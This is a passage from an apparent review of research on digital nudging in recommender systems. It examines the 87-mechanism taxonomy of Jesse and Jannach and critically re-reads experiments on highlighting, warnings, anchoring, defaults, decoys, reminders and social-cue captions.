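| Decision structure | 23 | 22 | 3 |
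| Decision assistance | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Social decision appeal | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 87 | 18 |

If the figures in the text were right, decision information would need 45 mechanisms to bring the total to 87, but the appendix lists 42. The figures 23 and eight appear in both the November 2020 preprint and the revision prepared for the journal. The figure of eight for decision assistance may be a slip, because the commitment subcategory alone has eight mechanisms and the four reminders bring the category's total to 12. The appendix is the better source for these figures because its entries can be counted and sum to 87.

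Whether there are really 87 different mechanisms is another matter. At least seven pairs in the appendix are very close to each other:

| Pair | What both do | Where they are listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create friction; speed bumps | Put a small obstacle in the user's way | Both under effort |
| Decision staging; structure complex choices | Split a large decision into smaller ones | Both under range or composition |
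| Micro-incentives; connect decision to benefit or cost | Attach a tiny gain or cost to an option | Both under consequences |
| Argumentum ad populum; following the herd | Rely on what the majority thinks or does | Both under social reference point |
| Limited time window; make resources scarce | Present an option as about to run out | Both under phrasing |
| Situated; just-in-time | Make a suggestion at the moment it applies | Reminders; commitment |
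| Change financial effort; hyperbolic discounting | Separate the purchase from the payment | Structure; information |

Most of these pairs arose because two sources used different words for much the same thing. For example, "create friction" comes from Caraban and colleagues, and "speed bumps" from Sunstein. Some pairs differ in detail. A deadline is not quite the same as a low stock level, and Sunstein's speed bumps include cooling-off periods. But Jesse and Jannach themselves treat "just-in-time, situated suggestions" as one item when they propose future research. Merging all seven pairs would leave 80 mechanisms.

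Duplicates within a subcategory mostly just inflate the total. The last pair in the table is worse because its members are in different categories. Suppose a shop recommends a camera and adds "buy now, pay next month". Two coders could follow the descriptions in the appendix and still classify this nudge differently. One who sees it as postponing a cost will choose "change financial effort", which is in the decision structure category, while one who sees it as separating the purchase from the payment will choose "hyperbolic discounting", which is in decision information.

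### Eighteen mechanisms studied and 69 not

Researchers cite the survey most often for its finding that most nudging mechanisms had not been explored in recommender systems. Jesse and Jannach counted 18 mechanisms as studied and 69 as unexplored. They found 16 papers that had implemented and analysed nudges in recommender systems, and three more that only proposed to do so. The studies covered nine fields, most often route planning and e-commerce. Jesse and Jannach interpreted "recommender system" fairly broadly, including one study on the ranking of web search results and another on an app for choosing a wireless network. Default settings and visual emphasis were the most studied mechanisms, with four papers each.

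The count of 18 mechanisms is slightly too high. Public commitment is on the list only because of Brown's paper, which is one of the three proposals that Jesse and Jannach say they excluded. Priming is on the list only because of a paper that offered a conceptual model and no user study. Without these two, the list has 16 mechanisms that researchers had tried on users.

The count of 69 unexplored mechanisms is too high by a wider margin. Eight of the supposedly unexplored mechanisms are among the fourteen that the same survey calls inherent in recommenders: customized information, simplification, hiding, changing physical effort, changing ease and convenience, partitioning options, following the herd and social influence. Customized information can hardly be unexplored, since most research on recommender systems is about fitting the list to the user. The Twitter study mentioned earlier is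 an example of hiding, but the survey files it under "make external information visible".

Near-duplicates also add to the number. "Argumentum ad populum" counts as studied because a paper on news recommendation used that name, while "following the herd" counts as unexplored. Anchoring is also among the 69 counted as unexplored, although Jesse and Jannach discuss an anchoring experiment. Recommending a particularly large backpack led people to pick larger backpacks on average, even when they did not pick the recommended one.

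Jesse and Jannach knew the main reason for such omissions. They point out in a footnote that some researchers test a psychological phenomenon in a recommender without using the word "nudging", as in a 2009 paper on decoys by Teppan and Felfernig. They found that paper but could not rule out that other such studies existed. This caveat deserves more prominence than a footnote, because their search required the word "nudge" or "nudging" and could easily have missed an experiment on ranking position or star ratings that used different terms.

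So 69 is best read as the number of named mechanisms for which one search, done no later than 2020, found no recommender study. The uneven spread across categories is probably more informative than the total. Of the 16 mechanisms tried on users, ten belong to decision information and only one, reminding people of a goal, belongs to decision assistance. Missing vocabulary could explain part of this difference too, but the search would have to have missed many studies of reminders and commitments to explain all of it.

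The survey ends by suggesting ways to fill the gap. Most keep the algorithm's order and add something to the list, such as a preselected item, a warning after an unhealthy choice, cheaper delivery for certain products or an endorsement by an expert. Others are push notifications at a suitable moment and an animated character that presents the recommendations. Jesse and Jannach describe these nudges as unexplored, although defaults, warnings and visual emphasis are already among their 18.

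### What have researchers tried since?

Food is the area that later reviews cover best. El Majjodi, Starke and Trattner (2025) classify the nudging strategies used in food recommenders in *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems*. They conclude that recommenders still have limited direct influence on healthy eating, and that nudges could help by making healthy options more visible and easier to reach. They also consider evaluations with users the best way to judge these systems, which is sensible because a test on stored data can show whether an algorithm predicts past choices, but not whether a nudge such as a label would have changed them.

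In 2026, Forberger, Reisch and colleagues published a broader review, *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*. They searched seven databases, this time including the ACM Digital Library, for studies on diet, physical activity and sitting less. They narrowed 2,064 records to 68 articles, which reported 94 evaluations with users. Of these articles, 52 concerned recommender systems, 11 concerned digital nudges, three combined a recommender with a game, and only two combined a recommender with a nudge.

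Among the 11 articles on nudges, the studies on food tested default rules, simplified labels and pictograms, warnings, ranking, and messages about what most people do. One study paired the nutrition label Nutri-Score and the environmental label Eco-Score with a social norm. Another added a message explaining the nudge's purpose, and tried letting people adjust the nudge or decide whether to have it. The studies on physical activity used information and motivational prompts. Most of these designs fit the four categories fairly easily. The message about the nudge's purpose is harder to place because it gives information about the nudge, not about any of the options.

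Forberger and colleagues cite the four-category version but describe nudges with the original three categories, which puts social norms back under decision information. A message such as "90% of users chose this option" is therefore decision information in their scheme and social decision appeal in Jesse and Jannach's. Forberger and colleagues don't give totals for the categories in their written results, but they name the individual nudges, so the studies can be regrouped under either scheme.

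The count of two combined studies needs the same caution as the count of 69 unexplored mechanisms. Forberger and colleagues left out any study that used digital nudges or recommenders without naming them, and they acknowledge that this probably excluded relevant work on shopping and on labels in online stores. They also argue that recommender systems can themselves count as digital nudges. If so, every recommender article in their review already involves a nudge. The count therefore covers only studies that combined a digital nudge with a recommender and named both. It is a poor guide to how often commercial or experimental recommenders include a badge or a preselected option.

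Forberger and colleagues write that the survey identified "18 articles" combining nudges and recommenders, but it found 16 papers and 18 mechanisms. They also report that 69 of the 87 mechanisms "have not yet been tested", without specifying that this means in recommender systems. Many of the 69, including automatic enrolment and precommitment, have long been tested in other settings.

Other researchers use the category names to describe a single design. *Towards Greener Choices* (Halimeh and Müller, 2025) has "Decision Information Nudging" in its subtitle. In a randomised online experiment with two kinds of items, Halimeh and Müller built nudging mechanisms into explanations of how sustainable a recommended item is. The label is useful here because readers can tell from it that the intervention changes what people learn about an item and leaves the list of recommendations unchanged.

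Researchers still rely on the survey's old count to measure the gap. Halimeh and colleagues cited the survey in 2026 as evidence that few mechanisms have been studied within recommenders. The obesity review does not update the count for other fields because it excluded e-commerce and its search ended in October 2023. A new count would have to search for the designs themselves, using terms like "default", "ranking position" and "popularity", and merge duplicate names before starting.

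## How do information and structure nudges work in a recommender?

To build a page, a recommender picks a few items from the catalogue, puts them in order, lays them out as a list or in rows, and gives each one a picture and some text. Decision-structure nudges change the selection, order, layout or effort involved in choosing, and decision-information nudges change the picture or text. A coder can in principle tell the two categories apart by asking which step the designer changed, but several experiments changed more than one step at a time, and researchers have sometimes labelled them by the wrong step.

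Most of the experiments are several years old, and few ran on a live recommender. Researchers typically built a mock shop or a fixed list and recorded one session per person. Only two of the papers in Jesse and Jannach's survey looked at long-term effects. This evidence is better for understanding how a nudge works than for predicting how much it would change users' behavior on Netflix or Amazon.

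### Making an item stand out

A green background would make the lentil soup on the invented recipe page more salient, or easier to notice. The effect depends on contrast with the other recipes, so it should fade if half of them have green backgrounds.

Jesse and Jannach (2021) tested highlighting in *Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices*. In two studies, 225 crowdworkers picked one recipe from a list of six in each of three food categories. The lists were not personalised, and the target was always the second recipe. When the second vegetarian recipe had a different background colour, it received 24.1% of the choices, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant, but with so few people per category, this doesn't rule out a modest effect.

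*Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation* (Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey, 2017) reports a more elaborate experiment on pictures. The researchers first tested whether people can see how fatty a recipe is. They showed 107 students pairs of similar recipes from Allrecipes.com, one with at least twice as much fat as the other. The students saw only a title and a photograph, and they identified the fattier recipe 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. A second group of 111 students also saw the ingredients and got 56.7% right. Yet when asked which recipe looked more appealing, people on average chose the fattier one.

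The photographs were part of the problem. In one pair, the picture of the fattier dish included vegetables that were not in the recipe, while the leaner dish appeared next to a cheesy pasta that was not in its recipe either. Elsweiler and his colleagues wanted to turn this reliance on pictures to the user's advantage. Their method had four steps:

1. Find pairs of recipes with similar ingredients but very different amounts of fat.
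2. Measure simple properties of each photograph, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and colourfulness.
3. Train a model on Allrecipes.com ratings to predict from these properties which recipe in a pair people will prefer.
4. Show people only pairs in which the model expects the leaner recipe to win.

In the final study, 138 people each chose one recipe from each of 16 pairs. They picked the lower-fat recipe 62.2% of the time. The figure was 65.2% for pairs selected by the picture model and 59.3% for pairs selected by a second model that also used popularity and nutrition data. The median difference in fat between the paired recipes was more than 8 grams per 100 grams.

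In their survey, Jesse and Jannach classify this study as "using visuals to increase salience", which belongs to decision information. But Elsweiler and colleagues changed which recipes people saw, not the recipes' pictures, so the study fits better under decision structure, as a change in the range or composition of options. It also had no control group. The researchers compared the result with 50%, and people could have picked a leaner recipe more often than that partly because it was the tastier dish, not only because it had the better photograph. To isolate the picture's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the same two recipes and show some people a dull photograph of the leaner one and others a bright photograph. The study does show that a recommender can find healthier substitutes that people will pick on a screen, though participants did not have to cook them.

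### Labels, explanations and warnings

A label puts one fact about an item into a word or symbol. The designer has to choose which attribute to show and what threshold to use, such as how little fat counts as "low fat". A label also affects how users see the items without one, since they may reasonably infer that unlabelled recipes contain more fat. Amazon adds labels such as "Topseller" to some items without changing the algorithm's order. Jesse and Jannach noted in their survey that there was little academic research on how well such labels work.

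Designers can reframe the sentence that explains why the system recommended an item, for example by writing "90% fat-free" instead of "contains 10% fat". The hotel and coffee experiments by Halimeh and colleagues, described earlier, are good evidence that such wording matters.

Warnings tell people about a drawback before they commit. *Nudging to prevent the purchase of incompatible digital products online* (Esposito, Hernández and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an emotional warning works better than a plain one. In a laboratory in Valencia, 626 people had ten minutes to shop in a mock online store, where they could buy five of 20 films and games. Half of the products would not work for the participants, who were in Spain using Windows, because the films played only in the United States or the games ran only on Apple computers. The researchers converted the money spent on a product into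 real money only if the participant could use the product and did, so participants had a reason to choose carefully.

Esposito and colleagues tested two warnings about incompatible products at checkout. One group saw a request to make sure that products were compatible with their devices, next to an empty circle. Another group saw a message that began "To avoid disappointment", with a sad face instead of the circle. A third group saw no warning. The plain warning had no significant effect (p = .482), while the emotional warning reduced incompatible purchases by 0.908 products (p = .015). The researchers conclude that appealing to emotion makes a warning more effective.

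Two problems weaken the evidence for this. The researchers acknowledge that they mistakenly included advice in the emotional message to check that products worked in the user's region. Half of the unusable products were films that didn't, so the emotional message contained useful information that the plain one lacked. The test of the three warning conditions taken together was also not statistically significant (p = .076).

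The figure of 0.908 also needs care because the effect varied with age. The published estimates give this formula for the change in the number of incompatible products a person bought:

change due to the emotional warning = −0.908 + 0.021 × age

If the researchers entered age in ordinary years, as their description suggests, 0.908 is the reduction for a shopper aged zero. The formula gives a reduction of about half a product for a 20-year-old and less than a fifth of a product for a 35-year-old. The benefit disappears at 43, and above that age the emotional warning is associated with more mistakes. Nearly half of the participants were 35 or older. At age 30, the same calculation gives a reduction of 0.45 products for the plain warning and 0.28 for the emotional one. The plain warning's estimates are too uncertain to show that it is better, but these results also provide little evidence that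 the emotional warning is better.

The experiment also tested how compatibility information was presented, and found that replacing words with logos made no significant difference overall. Moving the information from the product page to the checkout page reduced mistakes (p = .049), though again mainly among younger shoppers. This move changed the timing of the information but not its content, although Jesse and Jannach's survey describes it as "providing additional information".

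In their recipe experiment, Jesse and Jannach warned everyone who chose a dessert about its calories or alcohol. In the first study, 20 of 45 people (44%) then changed their choice, and 15 of the 20 switched to a dessert with fewer calories or no alcohol. In the second study, about 37% changed their choice. No comparison group saw a neutral message such as "Are you sure?", so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the warning's content and how much from the interruption. A pop-up warning usually combines decision information, such as a message about calories, with decision structure, because having to confirm a choice is a small obstacle.

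Rewording can also influence the recommender itself. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues rewrote product descriptions to exploit cognitive biases and tested whether this changed what large language models recommended. Such an edit might look harmless to a shopper, but if it changes the recommendations, the seller has changed the shopper's options through the text alone. A coder who saw only the finished page could not detect this.

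### When a recommendation sells something else

Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) found in *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process* that counting how many people choose the recommended item, the obvious way to judge a recommendation, can miss its main effect.

The researchers built two fictitious online shops, one with 18 backpacks and the other with 24 hotels. Half of the visitors saw one item marked as recommended, and the other half saw the same shop without a recommendation. The researchers picked the recommended item at random, which ruled out the possibility that people followed the recommendation because it was a good one. The backpack study had 164 participants and the hotel study had 239.

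Participants chose the item marked as recommended about as often as they would have by chance (6.7% compared with 5.6% for backpacks, and 3.8% compared with 4.2% for hotels), but they tended to choose something similar to it. When the recommended backpack was light, between 1.7 and 2.8 kilograms, the backpacks people chose weighed 2.26 kilograms on average. When it was heavier, the average rose to 2.60 kilograms. Volume and price showed the same pattern. In the hotel study, people's choices moved towards the recommended hotel's price, guest rating and distance from the city centre, but not its star category. The researchers suggest that people may have decided on a star category before they started.

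*New Hidden Persuaders* (Köcher, Jugovac and colleagues, 2019), a journal article by the same group, describes this as anchoring on the attributes of the recommended product. Anchoring is the tendency to judge things by comparison with a starting value, even an arbitrary one. The large-backpack result mentioned earlier comes from this article. A press release from TU Dortmund (2019), where the researchers did the work, adds a possible intermediate step, which is that shoppers pay more attention to products that resemble the recommendation and so choose them more often.

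The participants in the 2016 study were mostly students, and none bought anything, so the size of the effect in a real shop is uncertain. Some evidence from real shops suggests that the attributes of recommended products matter. In *Is It Beneficial to Recommend Differently Priced Products?*, Kumar, Wan and Li (2019) used a randomised field experiment and concluded that the relative price of recommended products can significantly influence demand for them. They estimated the gain from considering price when replacing recommendations at 5% of total sales.

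An experimenter who wants to detect this kind of influence has to record everything people choose. Forwood and colleagues (2015), whose study Jesse and Jannach include in their survey, did this in an experimental online supermarket that offered shoppers less calorie-dense alternatives to the products on their list. They measured the calories per gram of everything people bought and found no significant change. Because the measure covered all purchases, this null result is more informative than a low acceptance rate for the suggested swaps would have been.

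A "recommended" mark is a change to decision information because the 18 backpacks and their order stay the same. An ordinary recommender usually picks the large backpack and also leaves out most of the others, so people may choose large backpacks simply because the list contains little else. The experiments by Köcher and colleagues are valuable because they separated the effect of recommending a backpack from the effect of leaving others out.

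### List position

Changing an item's position works by changing how much attention it gets. Suppose that 90% of users look at the first slot on the recipe page, 30% look at the seventh, and one in ten of those who see the lentil soup click on it. Moving the soup from seventh to first then raises its clicks from 3% of users to 9%, even though nobody likes it any better. The recipe that used to be first loses clicks because fewer users see it. If that recipe was also healthy, such as a salad, the move may not make what people cook any healthier.

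These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on the layout. According to Jesse and Jannach's survey, Kammerer and Gerjets (2014) compared a list of web search results with a grid. In the list, the order affected which websites people chose and how long they spent on them. The grid substantially reduced these effects, perhaps because people read a list from the top but scan a grid less predictably. Kammerer and Gerjets named their sample size as a limitation, and people using a search engine have a question in mind, which people browsing films may not. Still, the finding is a good reason to report the layout alongside any effect of rank. A page that is a grid on a laptop may become a single column on a phone, which would strengthen the effect of the top position even if nobody intended it.

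Position can also distort how the effects of other nudges are measured. In the recipe experiment, about 20% of the control group's choices went to the second recipe, slightly above the 16.7% expected by chance. Jesse and Jannach suggest that this may have been chance or a position effect. They kept the order the same in both groups, so position could not explain the differences between the groups. But they always placed the target recipe second, and a nudge might have a smaller effect in the top slot, where an item already gets plenty of attention, or a larger effect further down.

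### Defaults and added effort

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. In a recommender, it might be a preselected item, filter or sort order. With autoplay, the default is that another video starts when the current one ends. The designer chooses the default, how visible it is and how much effort it takes to change. Two designs can have the same default, but changing it may take a single tap in one and a search through several menus in the other.

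In a recipe experiment, Jesse and Jannach preselected one of six pasta recipes, and the increase in its share of choices was not significant. The increase for a fish recipe with the message "90% of people liked this" was not significant either. When they combined preselection with the message for a sandwich, people were more than twice as likely to choose it as people in the control group (p = .017). They then used the combination in every category with another 50 people. The target received about 58% of the choices, and the difference from the control group was significant in each category.

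The first study used a different kind of food for each nudge, so it can't show that the combination is better than preselection. The target sandwich may have been easier to promote than the target pasta. The second study makes this less likely because the combination also worked for pasta. However, its participants were recruited separately, and only 50 passed the attention check.

The task may also have weakened the default. Defaults tend to work on people who would rather not think about a decision, but participants had to think because they rated the attractiveness of each recipe and wrote a short explanation of every choice. Someone choosing dinner on a phone might well leave a preselected recipe in place more often.

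Lee and colleagues (2011) had found a default very effective at promoting healthy snacks. Jesse and Jannach suggest why their recipe experiment had a different result. All six of their options were visible, so rejecting the default took one click. Participants in the earlier experiment had to press buttons to see all the options, and this extra effort may explain much of the default's effect. A pooled average for "defaults" would include both designs and be a poor estimate of the effect of either.

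The summary of results in Jesse and Jannach's survey also lists the experiment by Lee and colleagues under "no effects" because a decoy in it did not work, and leaves out the default that did. Anyone taking success rates from that summary would need to check the original papers first.

Even without setting a default, designers can influence choices by making one option easier to reach or the others harder. For example, a "cook this tonight" button that adds the soup's ingredients to a basket removes several steps, while an extra confirmation screen for the creamy pasta adds a step. Neither changes the list or the descriptions. Careful researchers would record how many taps or seconds each option requires, because "friction" can mean anything from a brief pause to a long form.

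### Grouping and decoys

A recommender can also influence choices through which items it shows together, for example by grouping them. If the recipe site has rows for pasta, meat and "healthy", people who spread their choices evenly across rows will take about a third of their recipes from the healthy one. If the site splits that row into soups, salads and grilled fish, healthy recipes fill three of the five rows. Streaming services routinely group their recommendations into rows, but grouping is not among the 18 mechanisms that Jesse and Jannach found in studies of recommenders.

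Another way is to add a decoy, like the journal's print-only subscription. In this invented example, the site wants to promote the lentil soup:

| Recipe | Role | Cooking time | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lentil soup | Target | 20 minutes | 4.2 |
| Chickpea curry | Competitor | 40 minutes | 4.7 |
| Minestrone | Decoy | 30 minutes | 4.0 |

Without the minestrone, the user has to choose between the faster lentil soup and the higher-rated curry. The minestrone is slower than the soup and has a lower rating, but it is faster than the curry. Because only the soup is better than the minestrone on both counts, the soup looks like the best choice. Researchers call this asymmetric dominance. The related compromise effect relies on an extreme option. If the site adds a five-minute salad with a rating of 3.5, the soup becomes the sensible middle choice.

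Teppan and Felfernig (2009) studied both effects in financial services and, according to Jesse and Jannach's survey, found that decoys influenced people's choices. In the snack experiment by Lee and colleagues, decoys had no significant effect. The results may differ because people can compare the numbers for financial products and easily spot an inferior one, whereas they may choose a snack because they feel like eating it. Two studies are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

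A decoy also has practical problems in a recommender. The user must see it near the target and notice that it is worse. An algorithm that ranks items by how much the user will like them would tend to rank a decoy like the minestrone low, so the operator would usually have to move it back up. The decoy takes up a slot that could have held something the user wanted.

Even without a decoy, the mix of products in a set can affect how people respond. *Product set granularity and consumer response to recommendations* (Tsekouras, Dellaert and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off for retailers and supports it with a large field study. A set is best overall when all its products are nearly as attractive as the top one, but people then find it hard to choose. When the products differ more, people can identify the best one more easily and respond more. This suggests that a recommender can nudge people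 towards its top item by showing it with less attractive ones, even if its designers only meant to offer variety.

### Combining colour and order

Real interfaces often combine several of these design changes, but researchers can test each one separately. For *Nudging towards security*, Turland, Coventry and colleagues (2015) developed an Android app that steers people towards secure public wireless networks. It lists secure networks first and uses traffic-light colours, with red for open networks, orange for secure ones and green for those that are both secure and trusted. When they tested the app, colour had a strong influence, order had less, and the combination worked best. Jesse and Jannach report in their survey that order alone had no significant effect.

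In *Nudging whom how*, an earlier report from the same project, Jeske, Coventry and colleagues (2014) asked a preliminary sample of 67 students to imagine that they were in a café with urgent work to submit. Each student saw five screenshots in random order and picked a network from each. The network names were made up and the signal strengths were identical.

| Screenshot | Students who chose a secure network | Share of the 67 |
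| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Android list | 18 | 27% |
| Secure networks first | 21 | 31% |
| Traffic-light colours | 36 | 54% |
| Secure networks first, with colours | 40 | 60% |
| Secure networks first, with colours, no padlock symbols | 66 | 99% |

The first four rows form a two-by-two factorial design. The researchers tested each design change alone, both together, and neither, which lets them check whether the changes reinforce each other. Order added three people without colours (21 − 18) and four with them (40 − 36), so the interaction, which is the difference between those gains, is one person. In this sample, the combination worked best because two separate effects added up, and most of the gain came from colour. Jeske and colleagues found that the combination was a significant improvement on the standard list, but they did not report a test of the combination against colour alone.

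The weak effect of order is compatible with Kammerer and Gerjets's finding for search results. Each student saw a whole menu in one screenshot, so the networks lower down were easy to see. The students also had no indication that the list was in order of security. Users of a recommender, however, generally expect the best match to come first, and they may have to scroll to see the rest.

A green label attracted attention and also marked a network as trusted, and the students' comments suggest that nearly all of them took "trusted" to mean secure. The traffic lights therefore belong under both increased salience and making information visible, two subcategories of decision information. To measure how much of the effect was due to salience, the researchers would have needed a screenshot with equally bright colours that had no meaning.

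The last row shows the largest change, which came from removing the padlock. Some students had thought the padlock meant they would be locked out, when it was intended to show that the network was secure. Without it, all but one chose a secure network. This is weak evidence of what would happen in a café, though, because a padlocked network usually asks for a password. Several of those 66 students might have picked a network they could not use.

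### Labelling the parts

Researchers classifying an interface should list its design changes and label each one. The wireless app would have one entry under decision structure (order) and two under decision information (salience and visible information). The sandwich with a preselected button and a popularity message would have one entry under decision structure (the button) and one under social decision appeal (the message). If researchers gave either interface a single label, they would attribute to one category an effect that two had produced.

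Each entry should also state what the researchers compared the design with. In the wireless study, "colour" means colour compared with a plain list, which is a different comparison from adding colour to an already sorted list. If an experiment tested only the complete interface, its result should go in a separate group for combinations rather than in the averages for single mechanisms. That rule would exclude the emotional warning from any average for emotional wording, because the warning also included a sad face and a fact about regions.

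Jesse and Jannach are more pessimistic, and argue in their survey that researchers have to evaluate a system as a whole, because several psychological effects can underlie one mechanism and designers can build it in many ways. That is a good reason not to infer the psychological effect from the result, but a factorial experiment can still measure what each design change contributes. Each additional on-off feature doubles the number of versions, so the experiment needs more participants. Four features need 16 versions, and ten need 1,024. A mock shop with 200 participants can test two or three features. A platform with millions of users could test many more and also check whether people still respond to the green background after seeing it every day for a month.

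## How do reminders, commitments and social cues work in a recommender?

Reminders and commitments, the two parts of decision assistance, require a site to know something about the user, such as what they want to achieve or when they will decide. A site can reorder a list or reword a label without knowing anything about the user. Social cues require information about other people, and most recommenders already have a lot of it.

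### Goals, moments and promises

A ranking algorithm learns from a user's past choices, but the user's goal is often to choose differently. On the invented recipe site, the user's history of choosing creamy pasta doesn't suggest that she wants to eat less fat. The site can remind her of that goal only because she stated it.

| Mechanism | What the site needs | Example on the recipe site |
| --- | --- | --- |
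| Goal reminder | A goal the user has stated | "You wanted to eat less fat" above the list |
| Just-in-time suggestion | The moment when she decides | A notification at 5 p.m. with three quick dinners |
| Planning prompt | An intention, and a time to act on it | "Which evening will you cook the lentil soup?" |
| Precommitment | A choice or promise made in advance | On Sunday she picks Thursday's dinner, and on Thursday the site opens on that recipe |

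The right moment for a reminder is harder to find out than the user's goal. Jesse and Jannach warn that timing can decide whether push notifications work, and the right moment depends on the user's situation and how far she has got with the decision. A recipe site has data on when she usually opens the app, but not on when she goes shopping. If it suggests lentil soup after she has shopped, the notification only interrupts her.

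Planning prompts are easy to write badly. Jesse and Jannach give the example "Do you plan to vote?", which only covers whether the person intends to act. An "implementation intention", as psychologists call it, also specifies when and where the person will act, so a recipe site would do better to ask users which evening they plan to cook a dish.

Precommitment works because a user who chooses Thursday's dinner on Sunday is not yet tired and hungry. It is still a nudge only if she can easily change that choice later. Jesse and Jannach's definition also includes letting users set a goal to work towards. By that definition, the recipe site used precommitment when it asked about her goal at sign-up, and it uses a reminder each time it shows her the goal again.

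Limits on viewing time can combine a reminder with a commitment. YouTube, for example, lets viewers schedule a reminder to take a break, so they choose both the goal and the timing. A message they can dismiss with one tap is only a reminder, but a limit that makes them wait or enter a passcode before continuing is closer to a precommitment. It also adds friction, which belongs to decision structure. An experiment on self-set limits would therefore have to report how hard the limits were to override.

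### Two route planners, two results

The main evidence on decision assistance in recommenders comes from a group in Athens that built a route planner to steer travellers towards trips with lower carbon dioxide emissions. Bothos, Apostolou and Mentzas (2012), in *Recommending Eco-Friendly Route Plans*, aimed the system at people who already wanted to reduce their environmental impact. That makes sense for a reminder, because people can only be reminded of a goal they already have. But good results with these travellers might not carry over to commuters who don't care about emissions.

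Bothos, Apostolou and Mentzas (2015) put the planner into an Android app that took its routes from a commercial routing engine. They tested it with a selected group of users in what they described as an initial qualitative evaluation. The app suggested lower-emission routes that these users would not otherwise have considered. According to Jesse and Jannach's survey, users frequently accepted the suggestions and were more satisfied.

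In a 2016 paper, the same three researchers tested persuasive messages in a route planner. According to the survey, they detected no change in behaviour that they could attribute to the messages, and they named their sample size as a limitation.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A traveller who accepts a suggested bus route might have taken the bus anyway, so acceptance can be high even if behaviour stays the same. The two studies also tested different mechanisms. Jesse and Jannach list the 2015 study under feedback, defaults and structuring a complex choice, none of which belongs to decision assistance. They list the 2016 study under defaults and reminding people of a goal. The encouraging result from 2015 is therefore not evidence for reminders, and the 2016 study, the survey's only test of a goal reminder on users, found no effect.

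That null result is weak evidence too, because small trials detect only very large effects. In *Watch your Emissions*, Bothos, Prost and colleagues report good acceptance in a related eight-week trial with 24 participants. Suppose a trial of that size had two groups of 12, and six travellers in the control group and 11 in the reminded group chose the greener route. The difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = .07).

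These studies don't show whether a reminder's effect lasts, because even the survey's two long-term studies, the 2015 and 2016 trials, ran for only a month or two. There is reason to expect some fading. Halimeh and colleagues point out that people may get used to a familiar nudge or come to resent it, and they cite research in which nudging within a recommender worked in the short run but lowered users' opinion of the system and their intention to keep using it. Reminders are especially prone to this because they work by repetition, and a user who sees "You wanted to eat less fat" every evening may stop reading it within a week.

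### Five kinds of social cue

A majority cue, such as the "most cooked this week" badge, shows what most people do. A group cue shows what people who resemble the user or are in the same situation do, such as others who cooked the same recipe. Group cues should be more persuasive if people care what others like them do, and a recommender can produce them easily because many algorithms already work by finding similar users.

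Expert and celebrity endorsements rely on one respected person instead of a crowd. Jesse and Jannach list them twice, in different subcategories, as "referring to opinion leader" and "messenger effect". The first means having a respected messenger recommend items, so it is hard to see how a coder would distinguish it from the second. As evidence, they cite a 2018 study by Huhn and colleagues that found a correlation between messages from experts or celebrities and people's acceptance of the information. The correlation could arise because followers trust the celebrity, or because people follow celebrities whose tastes they already share.

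Comparison needs data about both the user and others. The recipe site might tell a user, "You cooked two low-fat dinners this month, and the average user cooked four." This gives her a reason to cook more of them, but a user who cooked six could take the same average as a reason to cook fewer.

The remaining kind covers empathy and praise. An on-screen character might look pleased when the user picks the soup, or the site might congratulate her. These reactions come after a choice, so they can only influence later choices, and a single-session experiment is unsuitable for testing them.

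### The Turin news experiments

Jesse and Jannach counted two social mechanisms as studied in recommenders, both on the basis of one field study. In *When Personalization Is Not an Option*, Gena, Grillo and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments on UnitoNews, the University of Turin's online magazine. The magazine had no user accounts and showed everybody the same recommendations in a sidebar next to each article, so the researchers could change the caption above the recommendations while keeping the recommended articles the same.

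The first experiment ran from December 2018 to February 2019 and covered 16,134 user sessions. It compared a neutral caption with a group cue and a majority cue, each with and without a yellow box around the recommendations. The table gives the average number of clicks per recommended article.

| Caption | Without the box | With the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You could also be interested in..." | 12.10 | 28.27 |
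| "Similar-to-You Users who read this news also read..." | 12.76 | 26.64 |
| "Most Popular news" | 13.15 | 27.82 |

Neither popularity caption improved on the neutral one. The only significant difference between captions was that, with the yellow box, the group cue received fewer clicks than the neutral caption (p = .033). The researchers made nine such comparisons, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

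The box seems far more effective than any caption, but the published figures cast some doubt on that comparison. The paper reports 32 articles without the box and 42 with it, while the click totals and averages fit 41 articles in each condition. If the box appeared on different articles, they may explain some of its advantage. This doesn't affect the comparison between captions, because the recommendations were the same under all three.

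The "Most Popular news" claim was also untrue. Gena and colleagues scored every article, giving 30% weight to its share of page views and 70% to its share of Facebook shares per day. They then recommended the three articles with the *lowest* scores, to avoid articles that the university was promoting elsewhere and that readers probably knew about. The experiment therefore tested a popularity claim on articles that few people had read or shared, and some readers may have found the claim hard to believe.

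The second experiment ran from April to June 2019 and covered 20,933 sessions. Jesse and Jannach's survey reports this as the number of users, but one person could account for several sessions, and none of the sessions involved a popularity caption. All the recommendations now had the yellow box, with a caption that read either "This week's featured news" or "Featured news only available until" followed by the date of the next Saturday. Across 97 articles, the caption with the date received 1,504 clicks and the other received 1,349, a difference of 11% (p = .019).

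Gena and colleagues call this negative framing, since the deadline suggests a loss. But only one caption contained a date, so the test does not isolate framing. A reader could reasonably open an article sooner after learning that it would be gone by Saturday. In Jesse and Jannach's list, the deadline caption fits "limited time window" better than "framing". There was also no neutral caption this time, so the result shows only that the deadline did better than "featured".

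The researchers suggest that the popularity captions may have failed because university staff and students resist such appeals, because readers can judge a news item by its title alone, and because people have learned to ignore popularity claims as they ignore banner advertisements. More than 80% of visitors left after one page, so many may not have been looking for anything else to read. In a survey after the second experiment, only 37% of 461 respondents remembered seeing either of its captions.

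The caption's position is another possible explanation. It stood above the whole list, so it could not help readers pick one article over another. It could only persuade them to click on something, which is harder.

### When popularity changes what people choose

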